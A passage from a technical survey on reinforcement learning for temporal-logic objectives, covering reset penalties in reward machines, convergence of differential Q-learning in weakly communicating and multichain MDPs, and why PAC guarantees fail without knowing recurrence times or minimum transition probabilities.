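The threshold −1/p_min depends on how long a policy can go between resets, which depends on the transition probabilities. The threshold does not matter for FG a alone, because a policy that satisfies FG a can have an average reward of 1, and any policy that keeps resetting has a lower average even if the penalty c is close to 0. The size of the penalty matters when a policy can satisfy the objective while earning little reward.

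Suppose the objective is FG o ∨ GF c, where c is again the charger, so the robot must either settle in the office or visit the charger infinitely often. At each step in the office, a call sends the robot into the hall with probability δ. From the hall, it can return to the office or walk a ten-step loop past the charger. The robot can never settle in the office, so it can satisfy the objective only by continuing to walk the loop, which has an average of 0.1 and satisfaction probability 1.

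The alternative is to bet on the office again and again. The robot commits when it enters the office, collects 1 per step until a call comes, resets the automaton in the hall and goes back in. A round has 1/δ steps in the office on average, one of which the robot uses to commit, and two more for the reset and the return. With a penalty of size K = |c|, the average is

(1/δ − 1 − K) / (1/δ + 2).

For δ = 0.01 and K = 1, this is 0.96, so a learner that maximises the average chooses a policy with satisfaction probability 0. It chooses the loop only if K is above about 89. For δ = 0.001, K has to be above about 899, and no fixed penalty is large enough for every δ.

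In principle, a lower bound μ on the nonzero transition probabilities would help in choosing a safe penalty. If the product has n states, a recurring reset happens at least once every n/μⁿ steps on average, so any penalty larger than n/μⁿ is safe. But for 20 states and μ = 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed 2 × 10⁴¹ to meet this condition. Kazemi and colleagues tuned the penalty by hand in their experiments, with values from 1 to 150.

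Random termination is correct for every value of its parameter ζ when the best satisfaction probability is 0 or 1, but it cannot learn in one run because its sink ends the run. The reset machine removes the sink but adds a parameter that can be set incorrectly even when the objective can be satisfied with probability 1.

A large penalty also requires the learner to estimate averages more accurately. If c is below the threshold and a positional policy is within ε of the best average v from every starting state, with ε < v, then each of the policy's recurrent classes has a positive average, so the policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) studies how to find such a policy in communicating MDPs, but with rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling the rewards from the range between −K and 1 means the error must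 be below v/(K + 1) instead of v. In the example, with K = 100, the learner must estimate averages to within about 0.001 instead of 0.1.

### Resetting ever more rarely

Lemma 4.4 covers only positional policies on the product. Kazemi and colleagues show why with the two-state environment and the objective FG a. A positional policy can go to the state labelled a, commit, and stay there forever, so its average and its satisfaction probability are both 1.

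Another policy works in rounds. In round k, it commits, collects k rewards in the state labelled a, moves to the other state, resets and comes back. Each round has three steps without a positive reward: the commitment, the reset and the return. After n rounds, the average is

(n(n + 1)/2 + cn) / (n(n + 1)/2 + 3n).

With c = −10, this is 0.76 after 100 rounds and 0.97 after 1,000, and it tends to 1 for every c. The policy therefore maximizes the average, but it leaves a in every round, so it satisfies FG a with probability 0. A larger penalty only slows the convergence, because the share of steps spent on resets tends to 0.

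Kazemi and colleagues describe the policy as seeing a once, resetting, seeing a twice, resetting, and so on. The visit to the other state is essential, because if the robot stayed in the state labelled a while it reset the automaton, every label would be a and FG a would hold, even though the run in the product has infinitely many resets.

The reset machine is therefore not an optimality-preserving translation in the sense of Alur and colleagues, for two reasons. No single c works for all transition probabilities, and even with a suitable c, some optimal policies with unbounded memory violate the objective. The second failure matters less in practice because algorithms like differential Q-learning produce positional policies on the product.

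### Hard resets

After a failed commitment, the automaton for FG a is in a dead state, where the learner can waste many steps before it happens to try a reset. Kazemi and colleagues therefore replace all transitions out of such states, or better still all transitions into them, with an automatic "hard reset" at the same penalty c. The hard reset applies to every automaton state that cannot reach an accepting transition, so it never interrupts a run that could still be accepted, and the paper's lemmas still hold.

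Dead states of this kind come from nondeterminism. Kazemi and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.4 that in a deterministic automaton for an absolute liveness objective, every reachable state accepts at least the sequences that the initial state accepts. No reachable state of such an automaton can therefore be dead. The lemma does not cover the automaton for FG a, which is nondeterministic and has a committed state that accepts only the sequences that satisfy G a.

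### Environments with a one-way start

In a weakly communicating environment, where the robot may be unable to return to its first states, absolute liveness does not ensure that the product is also weakly communicating. Suppose that two ramps lead upstairs, that only one of them passes a mailbox, and that the robot cannot come back down. The objective F m, "visit the mailbox", is an absolute liveness objective, and the robot can satisfy it by taking the ramp that passes the mailbox. Once the robot is upstairs, the best average reward is 1 if the automaton has recorded a visit to the mailbox and 0 if it has not. Resetting the automaton upstairs erases that record, and the robot cannot go back to the mailbox to restore it. The product is therefore not weakly communicating, and a learner that took the wrong ramp, or reset the automaton upstairs, can never correct its mistake.

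Kazemi and colleagues therefore require a fairness objective, whose satisfaction does not depend on what happened on the ramp. By their Lemma 4.6, the product is then weakly communicating. They describe weakly communicating MDPs as the most general class for which a known algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy with the best average from a single stream of experience. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) have since given the first bounds on how many steps such learning takes in this class, in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*.

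The proof of Lemma 4.6 applies Lemma 4.3 to the part of the environment where the robot ends up, but does not account for automaton states that can be reached only by reading the labels on the ramp. For example, an unnecessarily complex automaton for GF c could start in a part that accepts at every second visit to the charger and move, on reading m, to a part that accepts at every visit. All its states accept the same sequences. If the robot shuttles between office and charger, its average is 1/2 if it passed the mailbox and 1/4 if it did not. No action upstairs moves the automaton from the first part to the second, so the product is again not weakly communicating.

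The link between average reward and satisfaction holds despite this gap. If the robot can satisfy the objective, it can reset from any product state and earn a positive average, so every recurrent class of an optimal policy has a positive average and, for a sufficiently negative c, contains no resets. However, the learning algorithms rely on all states having the same best average, which does not hold here. For GF c, the one-state automaton avoids this problem.

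## When average-reward learning converges

The standard average-reward algorithms estimate the best average reward with a single number, which is one of the unknowns in an equation they solve from experience. Their convergence proofs therefore assume that the best average is the same from every state.

### The optimality equation

Suppose that the best average, or gain, has the same value g from every state. The average-reward optimality equation then links g to a relative value h(s) for each state:

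g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · h(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and the sum is over all next states s′. The difference between two states' relative values is the extra total reward from starting in one state rather than the other.

For example, take the robot's upper floor and the objective GF c. In the office, the robot can work and stay there or drive to the charger, and both actions give 0. Leaving the charger is the accepting transition and gives 1. The equation becomes

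g + h(office) = max( h(office), h(charger) )

g + h(charger) = 1 + h(office).

If working were the better action, the first line would give g = 0. The second line would then make h(charger) greater than h(office), so driving would be better, which is a contradiction. Driving is therefore better, so h(charger) = h(office) + g, and the second line gives 2g = 1. The gain is 1/2, and the charger is worth 1/2 more than the office. Counting rewards directly gives the same values. A robot that starts at the charger earns rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and one that starts in the office earns them at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The first robot's lead in total reward therefore alternates between 1 and 0, which averages 1/2.

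In any solution of the equation, g is the optimal gain. Whatever action the robot takes in state s, its expected reward is at most g + h(s) minus the expected relative value of the next state. Over t steps, the relative values cancel except for the first and the last, so the expected total reward is at most tg plus a bounded amount, and the average is at most g in the limit. If a policy always takes a maximising action, these inequalities become equalities, so its average reward is g and it is optimal.

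A learner that doesn't know P works with a value for each action instead:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ P(s, a, s′) · max over a′ of q(s′, a′).

With h(office) = 0, the solution in the example is −1/2 for working, 0 for driving and 1/2 for leaving the charger. Under the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state, the agent shuttles between the office and the charger.

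### Why discounted updates contract and these need not

Discounted Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If two tables of estimates differ by at most d in every entry, one full round of updates leaves them at most γd apart. The update is therefore a contraction, and the errors shrink to 0 from any initial table.

With γ = 1, adding 10 to every Q-value adds 10 to every updated Q-value, so an error common to all Q-values never shrinks. Average-reward algorithms therefore subtract f(q), an estimate of the gain computed from the Q-values. If all the Q-values are too high, f(q) is too high as well, and subtracting it brings them down.

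But the subtraction can enlarge other errors. Let f(q) be the estimate for working in the office. Suppose one table contains only zeros and another has 1 for working, 0 for driving and −1 for leaving the charger, so the two differ by at most 1. The updated estimate for driving is 0 in the first table and −1 − 1 = −2 in the second, so the largest difference grows to at least 2. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) point out in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that such updates are generally not contractions and can even move two tables further apart. Their convergence proof therefore requires stricter conditions on the step sizes and the order of updates than proofs for discounted learning do.

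### Differential Q-learning

Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced differential Q-learning in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020). The algorithm keeps a table q and a separate estimate ḡ of the gain. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it computes an error δ and corrects both:

δ = r − ḡ + max over a′ of q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + αδ

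ḡ ← ḡ + ηαδ.

The step size α decreases over time, and η is a fixed positive number. Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 1, and the robot drives to the charger, returns to the office and then works. Driving gives δ = 0 and changes nothing. Returning gives δ = 1, which raises both ḡ and the estimate for leaving the charger to 0.1. Working gives δ = −0.1, which lowers the estimate for working to −0.01. After these three steps, driving already has a higher estimate than working.

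Each update changes ḡ by η times the change in the table, so ḡ depends only on the sum of all entries. Differential Q-learning is therefore a form of RVI (relative value iteration) Q-learning, a family of algorithms that Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced in 2001, in which the gain estimate is some function f(q). The link between ḡ and the sum also determines the limit of the entries. In the example, ḡ tends to 1/2, so the entries must sum to 1/2 in the limit, and they tend to −1/3, 1/6 and 2/3.

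The original paper assumes a communicating MDP. In its example of a non-communicating MDP, no policy leads from one set of states to another, so the two sets amount to separate problems with unrelated averages.

The original convergence proof also requires the solution q to be unique up to a constant added to all entries. The example above meets this condition, but a communicating MDP can violate it. Wan and colleagues give an example with two states, in which staying put earns 1 and crossing to the other state earns 0. The gain is 1, and any relative values for the two states that differ by at most 1 solve the equation, because crossing forgoes a reward of 1. In general, uniqueness fails in a weakly communicating MDP if optimal policies can stay in separate sets of states and travelling back and forth between those sets forever would lower the average.

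The resets of Kazemi and colleagues create products of this type. For the objective (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), the robot can commit to either room and earn a reward of 1 per step forever, and changing rooms incurs a reset penalty. The relative values of the two committed states can differ by any amount up to the reward lost by changing rooms. The product is communicating, but the original proof does not cover it.

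The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the algorithm can correct an initial error of any size, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise averages out. They must also decrease smoothly. Each state-action pair has its own counter, and a common choice is α = 1/n for the pair's nth update.

Discounted Q-learning only has to update every state-action pair infinitely often. Differential Q-learning also requires that every pair receive at least a fixed positive share of the updates in the long run, and that all pairs use nearly the same total step size over long stretches. With step size α = 1/n, a robot in a communicating MDP meets both conditions by following one fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability. A robot that explores less and less fails the first condition, because the share of updates going to some pairs tends to 0.

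The guarantee therefore applies to the greedy policy, not to the learner's own behaviour. For the objective FG o, "eventually stay in the office forever", a learner that tries every action at a positive rate leaves the office infinitely often, so its run violates the objective even if the greedy policy satisfies it with probability 1.

### From communicating to weakly communicating

The 2001 proof covered only unichain MDPs, in which every policy leads to a single recurrent class. Products with resets are generally not unichain because, for example, a policy may stay in whichever room it starts in. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs*, gave the first convergence result for weakly communicating MDPs and dropped the uniqueness condition.

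Wan and colleagues then showed that, with probability 1, the algorithms' gain estimate converges to g and the table approaches a bounded, connected set of solutions. From some finite time on, every greedy policy is optimal, because once the table is close enough to a solution, its best actions are also best actions in that solution. The learner doesn't need to keep updating states that are transient under every policy, such as the ramp in a building without stairs. It leaves them for good after finitely many steps, and the result applies to the remaining states.

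They tested this on a version of the two-state example and on a variant with an extra start state that the learner eventually leaves forever. In each, they ran differential Q-learning and another RVI algorithm ten times for 20,000 steps. In every run, the table ended in the predicted set of solutions.

The earlier proofs also had a gap in showing that the estimates stay bounded, which must be established before convergence can be proved. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) reports that the 2001 proof relied on an unproven assertion for this step, and that the later proof for differential Q-learning used an incorrect argument. The general theory in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) closes the gap.

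A table that approaches a set of solutions can still drift within that set forever, though ever more slowly. Yu and colleagues prove that it converges to a single solution under stricter conditions, for example when the step sizes are 1/(An) for a large enough constant A and each entry's share of the updates settles quickly enough. Which solution it reaches depends on chance, but this doesn't matter for finding an optimal policy, since the greedy policies of all solutions are optimal.

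Yu and colleagues also prove convergence for a slightly broader class than weakly communicating MDPs. It is enough that all states have the same gain and that a policy which gives every action a positive probability has only one recurrent class. The product for F c, "visit the charger at some point", meets these conditions in a communicating building but is not weakly communicating. A robot can avoid the charger forever, so the "not yet" states are not transient under every policy. But a robot that tries every action eventually reaches the charger, and the gain is 1 from every state. The theorem therefore applies if a simulator keeps supplying transitions from the "not yet" states. A single run stops supplying them once the robot has visited the charger.

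### Products in which the gain depends on the state

Most products of an environment with an automaton fail even this weaker condition, because automata record events that the robot cannot undo. In the petrol station example, the reward machine can never return from "more than one visit" to "one visit". The gain is 1 before the second visit and 0 after it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses this machine to explain why algorithms for communicating MDPs do not fit its translation.

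A multichain MDP needs a gain g(s) for each state and two equations instead of one:

g(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = max over the best actions in the first equation of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · h(s′) ].

The first equation keeps only the actions that achieve the highest gain, and the second compares rewards among those actions. With the two-state machine for F o, the gain is 1 in the office and 0 in the stairwell. In the lobby, taking the ramp gives a gain of 1 and taking the stairs gives 1/2, so the first equation excludes the stairs.

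Differential Q-learning cannot represent both gains with one ḡ. Suppose the robot has only one action in the office and one in the stairwell, and each keeps it where it is. An update changes the office entry by α(1 − ḡ) and the stairwell entry by −αḡ. Updating both entries with the same ḡ therefore increases the gap between them by α, whatever ḡ is. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the gap grows without limit and the table never converges.

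The resets in the previous section avoid this by making the product communicating, but only for absolute liveness objectives. Le and colleagues' general machine covers all ω-regular objectives, so it needs an algorithm that can handle multichain MDPs.

### A sequence of discounted problems

Le and colleagues return to discounting for this, but with a discount factor that keeps changing. Their Algorithm 1 relies on an existing method for discounted rewards that takes a simulator, a discount factor γ, a tolerated error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns a positional policy whose discounted return is within ε of the best. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, the algorithm calls this method with

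γ = 1 − 1/k, ε = 1/k and δ = 1/k²

and outputs the resulting policy πₖ. Theorem 16 states that, with probability 1, there is some k₀ from which every πₖ has the best average.

For the proof, assume first that every call succeeds and returns a deterministic policy. There are finitely many deterministic positional policies, so unless all of them are optimal, there is a positive gap Δ between the best average w and the second-best. For each such policy, (1 − γ) times the discounted return tends to the average as γ approaches 1. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a γ₀ < 1 such that these two quantities differ by at most Δ/4 for every policy whenever γ₀ ≤ γ < 1.

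Le and colleagues compare πₖ with a Blackwell-optimal policy π\*, which has the best discounted return for every γ above some threshold. Such a policy always exists, and it also has the best average. Once γ is large enough,

avg(πₖ) ≥ (1 − γ) · disc(πₖ) − Δ/4

≥ (1 − γ) · (disc(π\*) − ε) − Δ/4

≥ w − Δ/4 − (1 − γ)ε − Δ/4.

When k is also large enough that (1 − γ)ε ≤ Δ/4, the average of πₖ is at least w − 3Δ/4. No suboptimal policy has an average above w − Δ, so πₖ is optimal.

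The expected number of failed calls is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. Therefore, with probability 1, only finitely many calls fail, and every sufficiently late policy is optimal. If δ were 1/k, the sum would be infinite, and this argument would not rule out infinitely many failures.

The published proof (Lemma 22 in the appendix, which also yields Lemma 15) defines Δ with the wrong sign and ends with the bound 4Δ/3, which should be 3Δ/4. It also treats the set of all memoryless policies as finite, which is true only if they are deterministic. Randomised policies can have averages arbitrarily close to the best without reaching it, so there would be no gap between the best average and the others. The result holds if the method for discounted problems returns deterministic policies.

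The argument also holds under weaker assumptions than the paper's. π\* can be any deterministic positional policy with the best average, not just a Blackwell-optimal one, because πₖ's discounted return is at most ε below any policy's. ε also doesn't have to shrink, because it enters the bound only through (1 − γ)ε = ε/k, which tends to 0 even if ε is always 1.

Theorem 16 extends to reward machines because a learner can simulate the product of environment and machine. Together with the translation of ω-regular objectives, this gives Theorem 18, that a learner can find optimal policies for all ω-regular objectives in the limit. Theorem 18 solves Open Problem 4 of Alur and colleagues. It does not contradict their theorem that no single discounted reward is correct for all transition probabilities. For any given probabilities, every discount factor γ close enough to 1 works for the limit-average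 problem, and the sequence 1 − 1/k eventually gets close enough.

The unknown probabilities determine when that happens. In the lobby example, where the ramp takes 29 steps longer than the stairs, the ramp has the higher discounted return once γ exceeds about 0.9764, so successful calls return the stairs from k = 3 to k = 42 and the ramp from k = 43 on. If the stairs fail once in 100 attempts, the switch to the ramp happens at about k = 2,900. For a small failure probability p, it happens at about k = 29/p. A designer who sees the algorithm choose the stairs a thousand times in a row cannot tell whether it will later switch to the ramp.

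The calls also become harder. The relevant horizon of a discounted problem is about 1/(1 − γ) = k steps, and the state space includes the general machine with its exponentially many records of past transitions. Le and colleagues suggest reusing estimates of the transition probabilities from earlier calls. The algorithm needs a simulator that can return to the starting state, so it does not work in the continuing setting.

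### Learning in multichain MDPs without discounting

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) studies policy gradient methods that work with the average directly. These methods improve a policy by gradually adjusting its action probabilities. In a multichain MDP, the average can jump when a probability reaches 0, because the policy may then have different recurrent classes. Lee and Ryu therefore consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. These policies all have the same recurrent classes, so the average changes continuously as the probabilities change. The method finds a policy whose average is within ε of the best that such policies can achieve or approach.

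For ω-regular objectives, this average can be far below the optimum. In the product for FG o with the jumping automaton, the best policy commits in the office and stays there, with an average of 1. The method considers only policies that give every action a positive probability. These policies eventually leave the office after committing, which ends all reward, so they all have an average of 0.

With resets, a policy that leaves the office very rarely can average almost 1, so the method has something to optimise. But the policy still violates FG o on almost every run as long as its probability of leaving is positive. Lee and Ryu note that this matters in practice because neural networks with the usual softmax output always give every action a positive probability.

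Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give an algorithm that finds policies with the highest average reward of any policy. The learner must know which next states are possible for each state and action (the transition graph), but it doesn't need to know their probabilities. From this graph, the algorithm computes a decomposition due to Bather. It first finds the closed classes, which no action can leave, then the classes in which the learner can stay if it avoids certain exit actions, and so on. The remaining states are transient under every policy.

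All states in a class have the same gain, so the algorithm can run RVI Q-learning in each class separately, without the exit actions. At the same time, it treats each class as a single state of a smaller problem. In each of these states, the robot can stop and receive the class's estimated gain, or leave through an exit. Ordinary undiscounted Q-learning solves this smaller problem because every policy eventually stops. The gain estimates converge with probability 1, and from some finite time on, every policy the algorithm produces has the best possible average reward.

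This fits well with Le and colleagues' small reward machine for known transitions. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot shuttles between the office and the charger, and nothing once the robot has stayed in the office to work. The closed classes are the stairwell and the upper floor after a deviation, both with gain 0. The office and charger before any deviation form another class, with gain 1 and "work" as its exit. For this class, stopping is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. In the lobby, the ramp is therefore worth 1 and the stairs 1/2, so the robot learns to take the ramp, and no discount factor is needed.

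For ω-regular objectives, however, knowing the transition graph already reduces the task to reachability, so the main advance is for general rewards, where the graph does not show which class is best. Yu and Heidt suggest that a learner could discover the graph while it explores and refine the decomposition as new transitions appear, but they leave this to future work.

Their algorithm also cannot detect when it has reached an optimal policy. Yu and Heidt contrast this with methods that stop after finitely many steps and are correct with high probability. Those methods need further assumptions or, for multichain MDPs, a reduction to discounted problems.

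## Why no sample bound holds without further knowledge

Solving the sequence of discounted problems eventually yields an optimal policy, but a user cannot tell when. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee would solve this problem. The user picks an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and after N samples the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose value is within ε of the best. N may depend on ε, δ, the objective and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the user does not know them. Alur and colleagues use a variant in which at most N of all the policies the learner ever outputs may have values more than ε below the best.

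*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* notes that, for some ε and δ, learning ω-regular objectives is impossible in finite time. This applies only to a time limit that must hold for all transition probabilities.

### A jump from 1 to 0

Suppose a robot stands on a landing beside a stairwell and must never fall, written G ¬w. If it stays, the floor gives way with probability p at each step. It can also jump to a ledge where it is safe forever, but the jump succeeds only with probability p. If p = 0, staying has satisfaction probability 1 and jumping has 0. If p is positive, however small, a robot that stays survives t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, which tends to 0 as t grows, so staying forever has satisfaction probability 0 and jumping at once is the best policy.

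A learner can therefore estimate every probability to within a billionth and still choose the worst policy. If the floor is sound but the learner's model has p = 10⁻⁹, the learner jumps and is certain to fall. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if every policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment. They prove that safety objectives are not robust, using a similar example adapted from Littman and colleagues (2017).

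The limit average is not robust either. With a reward of 1 per step until the first fall, its values in this example equal the satisfaction probabilities. Discounted return is robust. With the same rewards and γ = 0.99, staying on the landing is worth 100 if p = 0 and 99.99 if p is one in a million. The general reward machine of Le and colleagues keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, but only for fixed transition probabilities, so it does not protect against errors in a model.

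### Two buildings that look the same

A careful learner could leave out of its model any transition it has never seen, but it may then leave out one that exists. Suppose that in each of two buildings, the robot can stay on the landing or move to a balcony, from which it cannot return. In the first building, the landing is sound and the balcony's floor gives way with probability p at each step. In the second, the balcony is sound and the landing's floor gives way with the same probability.

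In each building, some policy is safe forever, but for ε < 1/2 no policy is within ε of the best in both. If the landing is sound, a policy within ε of the best must stay on it forever with probability at least 1 − ε, so it falls with at least that probability if the landing is loose.

Alur and colleagues use such a pair to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives. Suppose one existed that, with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.9, output at most N bad policies. Let p be small enough that 2N + 1 samples contain no fall with probability at least 0.9. Then in either building, with probability at least 0.8, the learner sees no fall and most of its first 2N + 1 policies are good for that building.

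As long as the learner sees no fall, its data are the same as in a third building where both floors are sound. In that building, with probability at least 0.8, most of the learner's policies would therefore have to be good for a sound landing, and with probability at least 0.8, most would have to be good for a sound balcony. No policy is good for both, so these two events exclude each other and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, yet here they would add up to at least 1.6.

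For N = 1 million, p = 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough. A robot on such a floor stands for 20 million steps on average before it falls, and the learner in this argument gets only about 2 million samples. A larger N requires a smaller p. The learner could instead keep sampling until it sees a fall, but it would never stop if both floors are sound.

### Which objectives have a PAC guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H labels of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. "Be in the office after one step" and "reach the charger within 100 steps" are finitary, but F o, G ¬w, GF c and FG o are not. A finitary objective reduces to maximising a total reward over a fixed number of steps, for which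 PAC algorithms exist.

For every other formula, Yang and colleagues construct a pair of environments from a label sequence that ends by repeating some block forever. After any number of repetitions, there is a different continuation that changes whether the sequence satisfies the formula. For GF c, the block can be a single c and the continuation an infinite sequence without c.

In both environments, the robot goes round a loop that produces the block. At the end of each lap, one action leads with probability p to a region where the run satisfies the formula, and the other leads with probability p to a region where the run violates it. The two environments differ only in which action leads to which region.

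A learner that has not seen an exit can only guess, and in at least one of the environments it guesses wrong with probability at least 1/2. Since N samples contain no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, a failure probability of at most δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The bound holds even with a generative model, a simulator that can sample any action in any state. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on F h ("eventually reach h") and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising.

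These proofs depend on mistakes that the robot cannot undo. Suppose instead that it could climb out of the stairwell and choose a floor again, and that it only had to stop falling eventually, FG ¬w. It could then pick a floor at random after each fall and stay there unless it fell again. This policy satisfies FG ¬w with probability 1 in both buildings and requires no samples.

### The same obstacle with average rewards

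Limit-average rewards can express safety objectives exactly, so a PAC algorithm for limit-average rewards would also work for safety. Since no PAC algorithm exists for safety, Alur and colleagues conclude that none exists for limit-average rewards.

A translation made without knowledge of P can only change which quantity depends on the unknown probabilities. They determine which values of ζ are safe for random termination and which penalties are safe for resets. The general reward machine has no such parameter, but the probabilities still determine how long it takes to learn an optimal policy.

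Yang and colleagues conjecture that the relaxed objectives in earlier work, including random termination, are PAC-learnable for any fixed value of their parameters. This cannot be true of random termination without additional discounting, because reaching its sink is a reachability objective. If the accepting steps are exactly those in one exit region, the probability of reaching the sink equals the probability of reaching that region for every ζ. The learner then faces the same pair of environments as before. A fixed discount factor would allow a PAC guarantee, but only for the discounted return, and the policy that maximizes that return may not be optimal for the original objective.

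### Knowing how long runs take to settle

In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) restore a guarantee by giving the learner one more number, the ε-recurrence time. For a single policy, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of some recurrent class twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T among all positional policies.

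Two steps are enough on a sound landing, but on a loose one the robot must first fall, which for ε = 0.1 takes about 2.3/p steps, or 46 million for p = 5 × 10⁻⁸. A learner that knows T therefore knows how long to observe a landing before concluding that it is sound.

The ω-PAC algorithm builds a model of the product from runs that begin in the initial state. It treats an action in a state as known after k samples. In the model, every unknown action leads to an imaginary accepting sink, which encourages the learner to try it. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best positional policy in the model, runs it for T steps and updates the model. It stops when every action is known in the states that this policy can reach within T steps.

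With k large enough to estimate each probability to within ε/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of product states, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner's current policy is worse than 9ε-optimal for at most

Õ(|S|³ |A| T³ / ε⁴)

steps, where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. The learner does not need to know which transitions are possible.

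Perez and colleagues test this on a small grid with a trap, where a robot must visit two cells infinitely often. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives k ≈ 71 million samples for each action in each state. Every run they observed produced an optimal policy, and they suspect k is much larger than necessary.

An earlier guarantee, from Fu and Topcu's *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014), uses only the speed of the optimal policy, measured by a mixing time T. Within T steps, from every product state, the optimal policy must reach the accepting end components with a probability within ε of its eventual value. They state that, given T, the learner finds a policy within 3ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples polynomial in the size of the environment,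 T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The size of the automaton matters only through its effect on T, because the learner estimates the environment's transitions, which are the same in every automaton state.

In an example with eight states and T = 15, learning took 274,968 steps for an accuracy of 0.01. For an accuracy of 0.05, it took 55,321 steps and gave a satisfaction probability of 0.22 from the start, compared with an optimum of 0.22445.

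The two buildings show that this T alone is not enough. The best policy either stays on the landing or moves to the balcony in one step, so T is at most 1 for every p, yet the learner needs more samples as p shrinks. Fu and Topcu assume that the learner has identified all possible transitions once it has visited every state often enough, but no number of visits fixed in advance ensures this. Their result needs the graph of possible transitions as an additional input, and Alur and colleagues, as well as Perez and colleagues, describe it as assuming this graph.

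Knowing the graph without T would not be enough either. Suppose one action leads to the office with probability 2p, to the stairwell with probability p, and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, while a second action swaps the first two probabilities. Both actions have the same possible transitions, but repeating the first succeeds with probability 2/3 and repeating the second with probability 1/3. The learner needs on the order of 1/p samples to tell them apart. T is also on the order of 1/p, so a learner that knows T knows roughly how many samples it needs.

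### Knowing the smallest transition probability

A designer may find it easier to give a lower bound p_min on all nonzero transition probabilities. The learner can then rule out transitions it hasn't seen, because the probability that a possible transition never appears in n samples is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For an environment with 33 states, 2 actions and p_min = 0.01, the learner needs about 1,100 samples of each action in each state to identify the whole graph with 95% confidence.

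In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) try to avoid assuming, for example, that the optimal policy's mixing time is known or that every policy is certain to complete the task eventually. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) reports that this method uses p_min to obtain a PAC guarantee for LTL, but also requires a generative model. Such a model is rarely available for a real robot, because nobody can place the robot in an arbitrary state on request.

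Perez and colleagues show that p_min also bounds the recurrence time:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This makes ω-PAC usable when T is unknown, but the bound on T can be extremely loose. In the grid example, the smallest nonzero probability is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, although T is actually 19. The sample bound grows with T³, which greatly magnifies this overestimate.

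Majumdar and colleagues also assume p_min, but their learner only needs to return to the initial state. Instead of a PAC guarantee, they bound the regret over K episodes,

R(K) = (v\* − v₁) + (v\* − v₂) + … + (v\* − v_K),

where v\* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ that of the policy in episode k. If R(K)/K is 0.01, the policies fell short of the best by one percentage point on average.

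The learner first identifies the graph, then treats the accepting maximal end components of the product as goals and the others as traps. Before each episode, it computes a range for every transition probability and chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable values in these ranges. It runs this policy until the robot reaches a goal or a deadline passes, and returns the robot to the start whenever the robot enters a trap. If a policy looks good only because the ranges are wide, running it produces data that narrow them. The deadlines grow logarithmically with the number of episodes, K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret grows in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret tends to 0.

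The published test for goals is too strict for persistence objectives. It rejects a maximal end component if any of its states belongs to the set that a Rabin pair allows to be visited only finitely often. For FG o, it would reject the robot's whole upper floor because of the charger, although the robot can stay in the office forever. Standard graph algorithms correct this by searching for smaller accepting end components inside each maximal one.

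The constants in the regret bound are also large. The regret cannot exceed K, because an episode loses at most 1. For a product with 12 states and 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the bound falls below K only after about 900 million episodes, even if no deadline is longer than 100 steps.

### Bias span and transient time

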